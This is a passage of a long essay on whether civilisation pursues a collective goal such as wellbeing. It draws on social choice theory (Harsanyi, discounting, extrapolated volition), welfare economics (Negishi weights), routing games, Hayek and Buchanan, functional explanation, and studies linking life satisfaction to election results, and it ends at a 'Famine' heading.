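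Harsanyi assumed that each person is coherent under risk, which roughly means that they value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same of society's preferences. He also required society to respect unanimity, so that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. It follows that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

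W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

W is the value of an outcome for society, U₁ is its utility for the first person, and a₁ is the weight on that utility. If society also prefers anything that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, the weights are positive.

A coin toss shows why the utilities have to be added. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 0.5 for certain, or toss a coin to decide who gets 1 and who gets 0. Each is indifferent between the two options, so society must be as well. Adding the utilities gives this result because the sum is 1 in every case. Multiplying them would give 0.25 for the certain option and 0 for the coin toss whichever way it landed, so society would prefer the certain option even though neither Ann nor Bob does.

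The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society should not always be coherent in Harsanyi's sense. If Ann and Bob need a medicine equally and there is only one dose, giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it produce the same expected sum of wellbeing. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. A society that agrees breaks Harsanyi's assumption about risk, and it seems to have a good reason to.

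For societies that do satisfy the assumptions, the theorem still doesn't determine the weights. We can see how much they matter by giving Arrow's three voters utilities that fit their rankings:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Sum with equal weights | Sum if voter 3 counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Cold war | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hot war | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

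There is no longer a circle, because one option now has the highest score. That option is cold war if all voters have equal weight, and hot war if voter 3 counts three times as much as the others. Both results are compatible with Harsanyi's theorem.

Even equal weights aren't fully neutral, because giving everyone a scale from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to all three voters. A hot war might kill voter 1, while disarmament might only annoy voter 3. To correct for this, we would have to compare how much is at stake for different people, and we can't do that using only their preferences between gambles.

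Utility in this sense may not be wellbeing either. Voter 3 might want a war out of national pride and have a terrible life once it starts. The theorem also takes the list of people as given, so it doesn't settle whether a country with more people and lower average wellbeing has done better. It describes what a society's preferences must be like if they are coherent, but doesn't show that any society has such preferences. Someone who claims that civilisation aims at the wellbeing of all has to say how much weight each person's wellbeing gets, because otherwise a century in which the rich gained and the poor lost could count as either success or failure.

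### Plans that change as time passes

Fixing the weights may still not produce a stable goal, because people differ in how patient they are. Economists describe patience with a discount factor. A person with a yearly factor of 0.9 values a benefit next year at 90 per cent of the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years at 81 per cent. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a two-person household, Patience and Constantine. Suppose, changing their numbers slightly, that Patience has a factor of 0.9, Constantine has one of 0.5, and the household weights them equally.

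Patience and Constantine can each have 10 units of benefit now or 13.5 next year. The later benefit is worth 12.15 to Patience and 6.75 to Constantine, an average of 9.45, so the household takes the 10 now. If both options are pushed back by a year, the 10 units are worth 9 to Patience and 5 to Constantine, an average of 7.0. The 13.5 units are worth 10.935 and 3.375, an average of 7.155, so the household prefers to wait.

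Patience always wants to wait and Constantine never does, but Constantine cares so little about the distant future that Patience's wishes dominate any plan for it. When the year has passed, the choice is once again between 10 now and 13.5 next year, and the household abandons its plan and takes the 10, even though neither of them has changed their mind.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this is a general problem. If people have different discount factors, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity must either be inconsistent in this way or follow just one person. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), they also asked volunteers to choose on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three-quarters favoured the present in the way the household does, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time. For individuals who already have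 this bias, Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, show that if we can order them by how biased they are, their average is always more biased than the least biased of them.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can keep to its plans if it lets its members' weights change. Each year it multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. After a year, Patience's weight is about 0.64 and Constantine's about 0.36. The household then values waiting at 10.2 and taking the benefit at once at 10, so it keeps to its plan. However, Constantine loses influence, and after ten years Patience has more than 99 per cent of the weight.

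They argue that this can be fair. In one of their examples, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them half each. Ada spends hers quickly. If the planner weighs the sisters equally again ten years later, she will want to give Ada some of what Bertha has saved. Letting the original division stand seems more reasonable.

The argument works less well for a civilisation, because its members keep changing. Impatient people born this year have not used up any earlier influence, so it is hard to see why they should start with a tiny share. Millner and Heal accept that fixed weights may describe choices between generations more realistically. If so, a society could sincerely plan to conserve its forests from next year and then put it off every year. It would plan as if its goal were the wellbeing of future people but act as if it cared mostly about those now alive.

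People can also disagree about probabilities, although Harsanyi's theorem assumes they agree. Jackson and Yariv compare their result to the economist Philippe Mongin's proof that, in general, people's differing beliefs can't be combined into one set of probabilities.

### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps people's aims conflict only because many of them are mistaken. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) develops this idea as a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew more, and extrapolation is working out what that is. He describes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we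 wish we were, and had developed further together.

Yudkowsky names three problems with extrapolating a person's wishes. "Spread" means that the extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" means that they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as they are now. Only wishes on which people would strongly agree count as coherent. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a slight, confused preference of 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic, the attempt to act on them should fail visibly and safely.

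The result may therefore be a short list of agreements and not a complete goal. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the example that nearly everyone might want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. This is sensible advice for a powerful helper, but a society that agrees only on avoiding disasters doesn't yet have a goal it could use to decide what to build.

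Bargaining over the rest is risky if a few people are malicious. In a note from 2023 on the same page, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one bargaining method, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the talks fail. Suppose a good future is worth 1, and 1 per cent of people want to create a hell worth −100. For everyone else, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0, so the malicious minority could take almost everything.

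In *Humanity as an entity*, Novikov (2022) would let humanity's values stay contradictory where people want them to. An AI that served two competitors might help each of them against the other, which would respect what both want but not combine their aims into a single goal.

Growiec also uses extrapolated volition in his account of what humanity strives for. But extrapolated volition is what people would want under conditions that have never existed, so even if everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed, we would need separate evidence that civilisation is moving towards them.

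### Has humanity been building a utopia all along?

Thane Ruthenis's *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that many people's aims might form one goal because most people's values may converge at a high enough level of abstraction, perhaps on human flourishing. For example, if one person loves pizza and hates seafood, and another has the opposite tastes, their perfect worlds conflict, but both want tasty food. As slight support, Ruthenis argues that there are fewer things to disagree about at higher levels of abstraction, just as there are fewer countries than people.

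Ruthenis then sketches how this could work in history. If pizza-lovers rule for a century and seafood-lovers rule for the next, their particular preferences may cancel out while both improve the supply of tasty food. This would help explain why life has mostly got better. He says he doesn't strongly believe this view of history, and that there may be too much noise for it to be useful.

A commenter objected that agreeing to eat good food doesn't settle what anyone will eat. Two people can agree to make the world good while disagreeing completely about which worlds are good, and then they will disagree about everything they do. Ruthenis answered with a model of six possible worlds. One person ranks the first three a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, but both think the remaining three are far worse. They can therefore agree to aim for a, b or c, and b is an obvious compromise. The commenter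 replied by supposing that c is a flatworm's ideal world and b is the world as it is now. He said he wouldn't be happy with the flatworm's ideal, and he wouldn't stop trying to improve the present world because a flatworm liked it.

The model works only because it assumes that the two people's disagreements are small compared with what they agree on. The assumption may be reasonable for dinner, but it failed for Catholics and Protestants in the Thirty Years' War. Both sides wanted people to worship correctly, but they fought over what that meant.

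People can also describe their goals in the same words without sharing a goal. Two chess players both want to win, but each wants a different result. Similarly, everyone could truthfully say "I want food I like" without caring whether others eat well.

The historical version of the claim needs evidence that successive rulers built on each other's work, for example by keeping the roads and hospitals of the regime they replaced. Burning that regime's libraries would be evidence against the claim. We would also have to define flourishing narrowly enough that some periods of history could fail to promote it.

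### Will most people come to aim at the good?

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power will eventually hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it. They think this is unlikely, even if humanity avoids the worst disasters.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them reveals little about people's final aims. A hedonist and a desire theorist can both support a vaccine. If technology later let people redesign their lives completely, the hedonist might choose constant bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the desire theorist might think a very poor life. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare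 this to two people who start at the same place and walk in slightly different directions, so that they are still close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890 after the US government tried hard to stamp out the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People who approve of modern values will also see the trend towards those values as progress. Even where the progress was real, as with the abolition of slavery, it often depended on the victims speaking up for themselves, which chickens in factory farms can't do.

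They also doubt that discovering the truth about ethics would be enough. Even if there are objective moral facts, people might find them strange and refuse to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

Their conclusion weakens the claim about civilisation less than it may seem to, because they set a very high standard. "No Easy Eutopia", an earlier essay in the series (collected in MacAskill's *Better Futures*, 2025), defines a mostly great future as one at least half as good as the best humanity could achieve if things went exceptionally well. A world without poverty or serious disease could fall far short of this and still be much better for people than the present one.

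Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about compromise, which doesn't require a shared goal. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Annie can agree to stop littering if Bob recycles, and both will think the world has improved. Compromise works less well when people want the same resources for incompatible ends, and threats could ruin it. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, hands over his money.

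Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether people could reach a good future without aiming at it. A ship's crew who care only about their wages will still sail to the right island if the owner pays them only for getting there. They doubt that self-interest is enough to lead people to a mostly great future, but it might be enough for the more modest goal of making people's lives better. Someone who thinks so has to explain why self-interested people would serve other people's wellbeing, and the usual answer is trade.

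## Working out what decentralised exchange maximises

People who trade can benefit each other without caring about each other, as when Smith's landlord feeds the people who make his trinkets. This leaves open what, if anything, such exchanges maximise. Some processes that nobody directs have an as-if objective, a quantity that the process provably maximises or minimises although no participant aims at it. Competitive markets and road traffic show that this quantity need not be wellbeing, even when everyone involved is trying to do well for themselves.

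### The first welfare theorem

In a competitive equilibrium, people buy what they like best among what they can afford, firms choose their most profitable output, and prices make the amount people want to buy equal the amount for sale. According to the first welfare theorem, every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off.

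To see why, suppose another way to divide the goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new goods must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, because otherwise they could have bought something they liked better within their budgets. The new division would therefore cost more in total than the old one. But both consist of the same goods at the same prices, so this is impossible. Producing different goods couldn't raise the total either, because firms have already chosen the output worth most at those prices.

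The proof relies on several assumptions. Everyone must always want a little more of something. Nobody can be powerful enough to move prices. In their 1954 work on this model, Arrow and Debreu describe perfect competition as each buyer and seller treating prices as independent of their own choices. The owner of the only well in a village doesn't do this, because she can charge more by selling less. Everything people care about must also have a price. If a factory's smoke ruins the washing next door and the factory pays nothing for it, the factory and its neighbour might both prefer a deal that the market never offers them.

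Even where the assumptions hold, people often read too much into the word "efficient". If one person owned all the food in a country and still wanted more, the result would be efficient, because feeding anyone else would leave the owner with less. Most economies have a huge number of efficient outcomes, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another.

### Counting the rich person nine times

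Suppose Rita and Paul have 10 sacks of rice and 10 rolls of cloth between them. Each has a utility of ½ln x + ½ln y, where x is the number of sacks they have and y is the number of rolls. The logarithm, ln, means that each extra sack or roll adds less utility than the one before. Rita starts with 9.5 sacks and 8.5 rolls, and Paul with 0.5 sacks and 1.5 rolls. We can imagine that there are thousands of Ritas and thousands of Pauls, so that no one person can control prices.

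Rice and cloth are equally plentiful and equally popular, so a sack and a roll cost the same, say one coin each. Rita's goods are worth 18 coins, nine tenths of the total, and Paul's are worth 2. Each wants to spend half their wealth on rice and half on cloth, so Paul gives Rita half a roll of cloth for half a sack of rice. She ends up with 9 sacks and 9 rolls, and he ends up with 1 of each.

The trade raises Paul's utility from −0.14 to 0 and Rita's very slightly, to 2.20. A utility of 0 is just a point on the scale and doesn't mean that Paul's life is worthless. Paul and Rita then have no reason to trade again, although Paul would get far more out of another sack than Rita does.

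In *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Takashi Negishi (1960) proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the rate at which a little extra money would raise their utility. The proof assumes that the utilities are concave, which roughly means that extra goods bring no more utility than earlier ones did. It also assumes that doubling a firm's inputs never more than doubles its output.

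At these prices, extra money raises Rita's utility at a rate of 1/18 per coin and Paul's at a rate of 1/2. Their weights are therefore 18 and 2, so the market outcome is the one we would choose if we counted Rita nine times and Paul once:

| Rita's and Paul's share of each good | Rita's utility | Paul's utility | Plain sum | Sum counting Rita nine times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.69 | 1.56 | 19.57 |
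| 9 and 1 (market) | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 19.78 |
| 8 and 2 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 19.41 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 16.09 |

Negishi's method of proof also shows where the weights come from. If we weight Rita and Paul equally, each gets 5 of each good. Each share costs 10 coins, but Rita owns 18 coins' worth of goods and Paul only 2. She is spending less than she has and he is spending more, so we raise her weight, lower his, and divide the goods again. Negishi proved that some set of weights makes everybody's spending match their income. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, but in a market they depend on who owns what. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, points out that the people who need goods least get the greatest weight.

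Negishi weights have affected research on climate policy. In a 1996 model, the economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used them to combine the interests of different regions. With these weights, a dollar of extra consumption counts the same in a rich region as in a poor one, even though it would do much more for a poor family.

The market outcome could still maximise total wellbeing if Rita got nine times as much out of every good as Paul does. Her marginal utility of income would then be 9/18, the same as his, and the two weights would be equal. But defending the market outcome this way requires evidence that the rich enjoy things so much more intensely, and it is hard to think of any.

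Many early economists reasoned in the opposite direction. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, they defined the social optimum as the greatest sum of utilities and inferred that society should redistribute income, because a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The usual worry is that people will produce less if they can't keep what they earn. In our example, equal shares would still give a higher sum of utilities than the market outcome as long as output of each good stayed above 6 of the original 10 units. At 6 units, Rita and Paul would get 3 of each good and the sum would be 2.20, the same as in the market outcome.

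We can sometimes calculate Negishi's weights before we know the outcome, which matters because they might otherwise look like a trick. *Aggregation of Utility Functions*, a 1958 paper, shows that a community has a single utility function if everyone's income is fixed and their utilities meet certain conditions. In the simplest case, one of these conditions is that doubling a person's goods doubles their utility. We can describe Rita's and Paul's tastes with utilities of this kind. Their weights are then their shares of the wealth, so we can write down what the market will maximise before anyone has traded.

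### Two roads into town

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou described a case in which an undirected process has an as-if objective that is bad for everyone. Two roads lead from a suburb into town. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so half an hour if half of them do and an hour if they all do. The second road is never slower than the first, so every driver takes it, and they all spend an hour driving.

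If half the drivers took each road, half would still need an hour but the rest would need only 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. No driver has a reason to switch to the first road, though, because switching would save time only for other drivers.

Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, explains what the drivers do minimise. Suppose there are ten drivers, and the second road takes n/10 hours if n of them use it. If they join it one at a time, and we ignore the delay from later arrivals, the first driver's trip takes 0.1 hours, the second's takes 0.2, and so on. The drivers minimise the total of these times plus an hour for each driver still on the first road. When the seventh driver switches to the second road, that driver's trip falls from 1 hour to 0.7, and the total also falls by 0.3. Whenever a driver switches, the total changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time,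 so drivers who save time for themselves also lower the total.

With a very large number of drivers, the total per driver becomes

x²/2 + 1 − x

which is lowest when everyone uses the second road. The average travel time is x² + 1 − x. The two formulas differ because each driver's own time includes the congestion they meet but not the delay they cause:

| Share on the second road | Average time in hours | Quantity the drivers minimise |
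|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A quantity like the one in the last column is a potential function. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that one exists for every congestion game, in which the cost of using something depends only on how many people use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that any game with an exact potential function has the same structure as a congestion game. Many interactions have no such function. Even drivers on a road network can lack a stable outcome if some control much more traffic than others. Roughgarden gives an example in which two players keep changing routes forever.

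The drivers would pass the feedback test described earlier. If police sent half of them down the first road one morning and then left, drivers would gradually return to the second road until it took an hour again. The process restores a state that none of the drivers wants, so a state can be the goal of a process without being good for the people in it.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess found an even stranger case in 1968. Suppose there are two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. The congested stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. Half the drivers take each route, and everyone needs an hour and a half. The council then builds a link in the middle that takes no time to cross, so drivers can use both congested stretches and avoid both fixed ones. Everyone does so, and the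 trip now takes two hours. Yet the potential function, which the drivers' choices minimise, falls from 1.25 to 1, so the link is an improvement by that measure.

How much time selfish driving wastes depends on how quickly the roads clog. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if delays rise in a straight line with traffic, selfish driving takes at most 4/3 as much total time as the best arrangement. Pigou's roads reach this limit, since 1 is 4/3 of 0.75. If delays can rise more steeply, the ratio has no limit. For example, if the second road took x¹⁰ hours, everyone would still use it and take an hour, but sending about a fifth of the drivers down the first road would cut the average to 0.28 hours. But Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, however quickly the roads clog, selfish drivers spend no more time in total than a perfect planner would need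 for twice as much traffic.

The drivers' as-if objective can change if they have to pay for the delay they cause. Roughgarden describes a toll on each road equal to the value of the delay that one more driver causes the others. On Pigou's second road, the right toll is worth half an hour. If half the drivers use that road, the trip takes them half an hour, and with the toll it is as bad as the hour on the first road, so nobody wants to switch. This split makes the average travel time as short as possible. But each driver still loses an hour, or the equivalent in time and money, so they gain only if the council spends the toll money on something they value.

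Negishi's theorem is weaker than the result about roads in that it describes where a market can come to rest but doesn't show that the market will get there. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described economies in which prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand, yet circle the equilibrium forever. Such an economy has a state that maximises a weighted sum of utilities, but it never settles there, so it would fail the feedback test.

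### Getting what you want and living well

In a market, utility measures only what people choose, though so far we have treated it as a measure of how well someone's life goes. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes the economist Herb Gintis, who said that his colleagues treat it as "a good thing that individuals have what they want" and assume that people are the best judges of their own wants. This assumption is often reasonable, since Paul probably knows better than an official whether he needs rice or cloth.

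Cigarettes show that people may prefer trades that reduce their wellbeing. About two-thirds of American smokers say in surveys that they want to quit, and the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills up to half of its users who don't. Suppose a woman who has tried to give up five times buys a packet on her way to work. She prefers the cigarettes to her money, and the shopkeeper prefers the money. If we ignore the smoke that other people breathe in, the trade counts as an improvement by the standard in the welfare theorem, even though it may make her life worse and shorter.

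An economist could reply that her real preference is the one she would have if she were calm and well informed. This brings the theory closer to wellbeing, but the theorem then no longer applies. Her purchases reflect what she wants at the shop counter, and the tobacco company responds to those purchases. A market could perfectly satisfy the preferences she acts on and still leave her considered wish to quit unsatisfied for forty years.

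### Hayek's order without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it was a mistake to look for a market's goal. In *The Confusion of Language in Political Thought* (1968), he used two Greek words for different kinds of order. A *taxis* is an arrangement that somebody makes for a purpose, such as an army. A *cosmos*, such as a market, forms without anyone designing it, and Hayek held that it has no purpose of its own, although people can use it for many different and even conflicting purposes.

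Hayek complained that the word "economy" hides the difference between a household and a market. Parents can decide that shoes matter more than a holiday and spend accordingly, but a market has no such ranking of ends. He therefore suggested calling the market order a "catallaxy", from a Greek verb that meant both "to exchange" and "to turn from an enemy into a friend".

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek argued that people with different aims would fight over the same resources if they could cooperate only by agreeing on a purpose. Trade lets them help each other without that agreement, and sometimes without knowing each other's aims. For example, a baker who hates war may sell bread to a soldier.

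Hayek saw that judging needs by the prices people offer is circular, because what they can offer depends on their incomes, which depend on the market. He also accepted that a market doesn't ensure that more important needs are met before less important ones. The "somewhat more modest aim" he claimed for competition was that people produce whatever they produce at the lowest possible cost. He thought governments could guarantee a minimum income outside the market, but that adjusting market incomes to fit an ideal of fairness would leave less for everyone to share.

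The political theorist Gus diZerega accepts Hayek's account of markets but doesn't share his confidence in them. In *Boundaries and Conflict Between Social and Ecological Emergent Orders*, he agrees that orders of this kind arise from people pursuing whatever goals they like. But he argues that the feedback that guides each order, such as prices in a market or reputation among scientists, reflects much simpler values than people have. A forester may love an old wood, for example, but the price of timber doesn't include what the wood means to her. An order without a purpose can therefore still push people towards some results and away from others they care about.

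### Buchanan's objection to as-if objectives

Buchanan, who had denied that society has ends, later made a more radical claim about markets in a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*. He was responding to the common remark that a market looks like the work of an all-knowing designer. Economists who say this usually mean that a designer who knew everyone's utilities and resources could produce the same result by command. On that view, a market is just a convenient way of finding an answer that already exists.

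Buchanan denied that the question of what exchange maximises has an answer before people trade. He argued that people find out what they will choose only when they have to choose, rather than consulting a complete list of preferences they already have. Afterwards an economist can describe their decisions "in terms of 'as if' functions", but people created those functions by choosing. Even a perfect designer could not have known them in advance, unless people lacked free will. He concluded that the order of a market is whatever emerges from voluntary exchange, and that economists should stop treating markets as means to a separate end called efficiency.

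### Whether the theorems refute them

Negishi's theorem is compatible with Hayek's main claim. The weighted sum is not a ranking that Rita and Paul share, and neither of them uses it to decide anything. It also changes when wealth changes hands, unlike a person's priorities. A mother who thinks medicine matters more than toys still thinks so after someone steals her purse. But if a court gave Rita and Paul each half of their combined goods, the same kind of trading would maximise a sum with equal weights.

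Hayek argued that a cosmos has no purpose because nobody made it deliberately, which amounts to using the intention test. His own description suggests the opposite answer on the feedback test. *Outgrowing Methodological Individualism* (diZerega, 2021) quotes a later passage in which Hayek says that the elements of lasting structures act so as "to restore the order of the whole if it is disturbed". A market that did this could have a goal in the looser sense, although the state it restored might be no better for people than a crowded road.

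Hayek went too far when he said we cannot judge a market by adding up particular results. Every driver on Pigou's roads wants a shorter trip, and we can add up the hours. We can also apply a standard Hayek recommended: improve the prospects of a person picked at random. If you had an equal chance of being Rita or Paul, your expected utility would be 1.10 under the market outcome and 1.61 under equal shares. Hayek would object that equalising incomes leaves less to share. He may be right, but in this example it would have to reduce the total by at least four of the ten units to cancel out the gain, and we could find out whether it did only by comparing results.

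The theorems can't refute Buchanan, because they assume the fixed preferences that he says don't exist. His point is a good one for new products. In 1990 hardly anyone had a view about how much they would pay for a smartphone, so no planner could have looked it up. His point is much less convincing for commuters, who know before they leave home that they would rather arrive sooner. Traffic engineers can often predict roughly which road commuters will take, and this doesn't make the choice less free.

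Buchanan's definition of order also leaves out what people own when they start trading. Voluntary exchange could leave Rita and Paul with 9 and 1, or with 5 and 5 if they had started with equal wealth, and on his view both results are equally orderly. We have to look at how they live afterwards to find out which is better for them.

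## Looking for a mechanism that holds a process to wellbeing

Traffic goes back to a crowded road because each driver reacts to delays. Anyone who says that civilisation has wellbeing as its goal needs to decide what would count as a comparable mechanism, one that reacts when people's lives get worse, and then look for real examples. The usual mistake is to show that an institution benefits people and conclude that it exists because of the benefit.

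### Explaining a practice by its benefits

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended explaining a practice by its effects. On his reading, Marx held that a society's system of property lasts as long as it helps the society become more productive. Cohen thought we could accept such a claim without knowing how the benefit keeps the system in place, if we had evidence for what he called a consequence law. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* gives the form of such a law as "If (if A, then B), then A". For example, if a hospital would save many lives in a town, the town gets a hospital. We could test this by checking whether hospitals appear where they would save lives and not elsewhere. Cohen compared our position to that of naturalists before Darwin, who had good reason to think birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, even though they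 couldn't explain how this came about.

A third factor may produce the pattern, an objection AcaWiki also mentions. Suppose busy ports have the most disease because ships bring it in. The ships also bring missionaries, who build hospitals to win converts and would build them in a healthy port too. Hospitals then appear where they save the most lives, but saving lives doesn't explain why they are there.

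Jon Elster therefore insisted on a mechanism. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), he held that a benefit explains a practice only if five conditions are met:

1. The benefit is an effect of the practice.
2. It is good for some group.
3. The people who carry out the practice don't intend it.
4. The group doesn't recognise the benefit, or doesn't realise that the practice causes it.
5. The benefit keeps the practice going through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

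Elster accepted that one familiar account of firms has the right form. Suppose bakers set their prices by habit. Those whose habits happen to be profitable stay in business and expand, while the others close. After a while most bakers have profitable habits, even if none of them knows why the habits work.

The third and fourth conditions separate functions from plans. If a council builds a hospital to save lives, its intention explains the hospital and we don't need a function. We can relax these two conditions here, because a society that knowingly looked after its members would still have their wellbeing as a goal. The important condition is the fifth, which a hospital meets if, for example, the patients it cures vote to keep it open. Justin Schwartz's *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism* argues that Elster's emphasis on mechanisms supports functional explanation better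 than Cohen's laws do, although Elster was criticising the Marxists who used it.

Philip Pettit thought that even Elster's loop was too strict a requirement. In a 1996 article on functional explanation, he argued that a benefit can explain why a practice is resilient even if it has never yet been needed to keep the practice going. Suppose a town's lawyers belong to the golf club because they enjoy golf, and they also meet clients there. Meeting clients played no part in why they joined. But if golf went out of fashion, lawyers who left would lose business and some would come back. This benefit makes their membership more secure than a taste for golf alone would. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, adds that economists need such explanations too if they want to apply self-interest to life outside the market, where people seldom calculate.

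Pettit's version is close to the feedback test, since both depend on what would happen after a disturbance. But it is easy to abuse, because anyone can say that a practice would be restored if it failed. The best evidence comes from cases where the benefit really was lost and we can see what people did next.

Five mechanisms might hold a society to its members' wellbeing:

| Mechanism | What registers a loss | What can restore the benefit | Who is left out |
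|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Votes against the government | New policies or new ministers | Children, foreigners, future people |
| Press and opposition in a famine | Reports of starvation | Food, or paid work to buy it | People with slow, undramatic hunger |
| Emigration | Departures | Concessions to those who might leave | People who can't leave, or whom nobody would miss |
| Labour shortage | Unfilled jobs | Better pay and conditions | People who can't work |
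| Fear of revolt | Riots and strikes | Reform | People too few or scattered to be a threat |

### Elections

Voters could hold governments to wellbeing by rewarding them when life is going well and punishing them when it isn't. George Ward's *Is Happiness a Predictor of Election Results?* (2015) tests this with 153 parliamentary elections in 15 European countries between 1973 and 2012, using 134 of them in the main analysis. Twice a year, the Eurobarometer survey asks roughly a thousand people in each country to rate their life satisfaction on a four-point scale. Ward used the last survey before each election, taken about four months earlier on average, and compared each country with itself at other times. He also controlled for the governing parties' previous vote and for features of the party system.

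A rise of one standard deviation in life satisfaction, a typical variation, was associated with about 8.5 percentage points more of the vote for the governing parties. Some of this reflected the economy. When Ward added growth, unemployment and inflation to the analysis, the figure for life satisfaction fell to 6.6 points, compared with 3.5 for economic growth. As a check, he tested whether life satisfaction in the year after an election predicted its result, and found no significant link. *Happiness and Voting* (Ward, 2020), the published version of the research, reports similar patterns in individuals' voting intentions.

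People might be happier because their party is in power, rather than supporting it because they are happy. *Happy Voters*, by Federica Liberini and colleagues, addresses this by studying British people whose husband or wife had died. Their life satisfaction fell, and so did their support for the government, although the government was almost never responsible for the death. *Happiness and Voting Behavior* (Ward, 2019) reports that the study followed 4,882 people, and that those who became satisfied with life were 1.6 percentage points more likely to support the governing party, even after allowing for their finances.

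So unhappiness does seem to change votes, but if widows blame the government for their bereavement, the mechanism is crude. A government can lose votes because of a bad flu season and keep them despite a bad policy whose effects come later.

Later studies mostly find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. Chan, Solomon and Cheung (2022), in *Changes in Subjective Well-Being Predict Changes in U.S. ... Election Outcomes*, registered their analysis in advance and used surveys of 3.2 million Americans. In presidential elections, a county whose average life satisfaction fell by one point on the ten-point ladder swung against the governing party by only 0.49 percentage points. The swing in Senate elections was 0.84 points, and the results for the House of Representatives were mixed, with some in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues note that half a point more life satisfaction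 might have given Donald Trump a win in Georgia in 2020, but that would be a very large change for a whole state. Average life satisfaction in the UK fell by only about a third of a point between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic.

Cotofan (2026), in *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report*, compared 95 regional results from eight UK general elections. Regions were more likely to vote for the government when their life satisfaction was higher. In its summary of the report, the World Wellbeing Movement (2026), which campaigns for governments to prioritise wellbeing, puts the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise at about 4.5 percentage points. It also advertises an effect of 30 points for a one-point rise on a seven-point scale, but that rise is 6.7 standard deviations, so the figure is an extrapolation far beyond normal changes.

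In Elster's terms, the practice is a set of policies, and the loop passes through voters who keep the policies going by re-electing the government. These studies are good evidence that satisfied voters do this, but they provide much less evidence about whether voting out a government improves people's lives. In 2024, when British voters removed the Conservatives after fourteen years, average life satisfaction was 7.46, well below its peak of 7.71 in 2019. In 2025 it was 7.51. The new government had been in office for less than a year by then, so it is too early to judge it by this figure, but the feedback test requires life satisfaction to recover after the government changes.

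Elections may also give too little weight to the people who are worst off. Ward describes an American survey from 2000 in which people who were very satisfied with their lives were 6.7 percentage points more likely to vote than people who were not very satisfied, after allowing for education and other differences. A government that wanted only to be re-elected could neglect people who were too miserable to vote.

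### Famine

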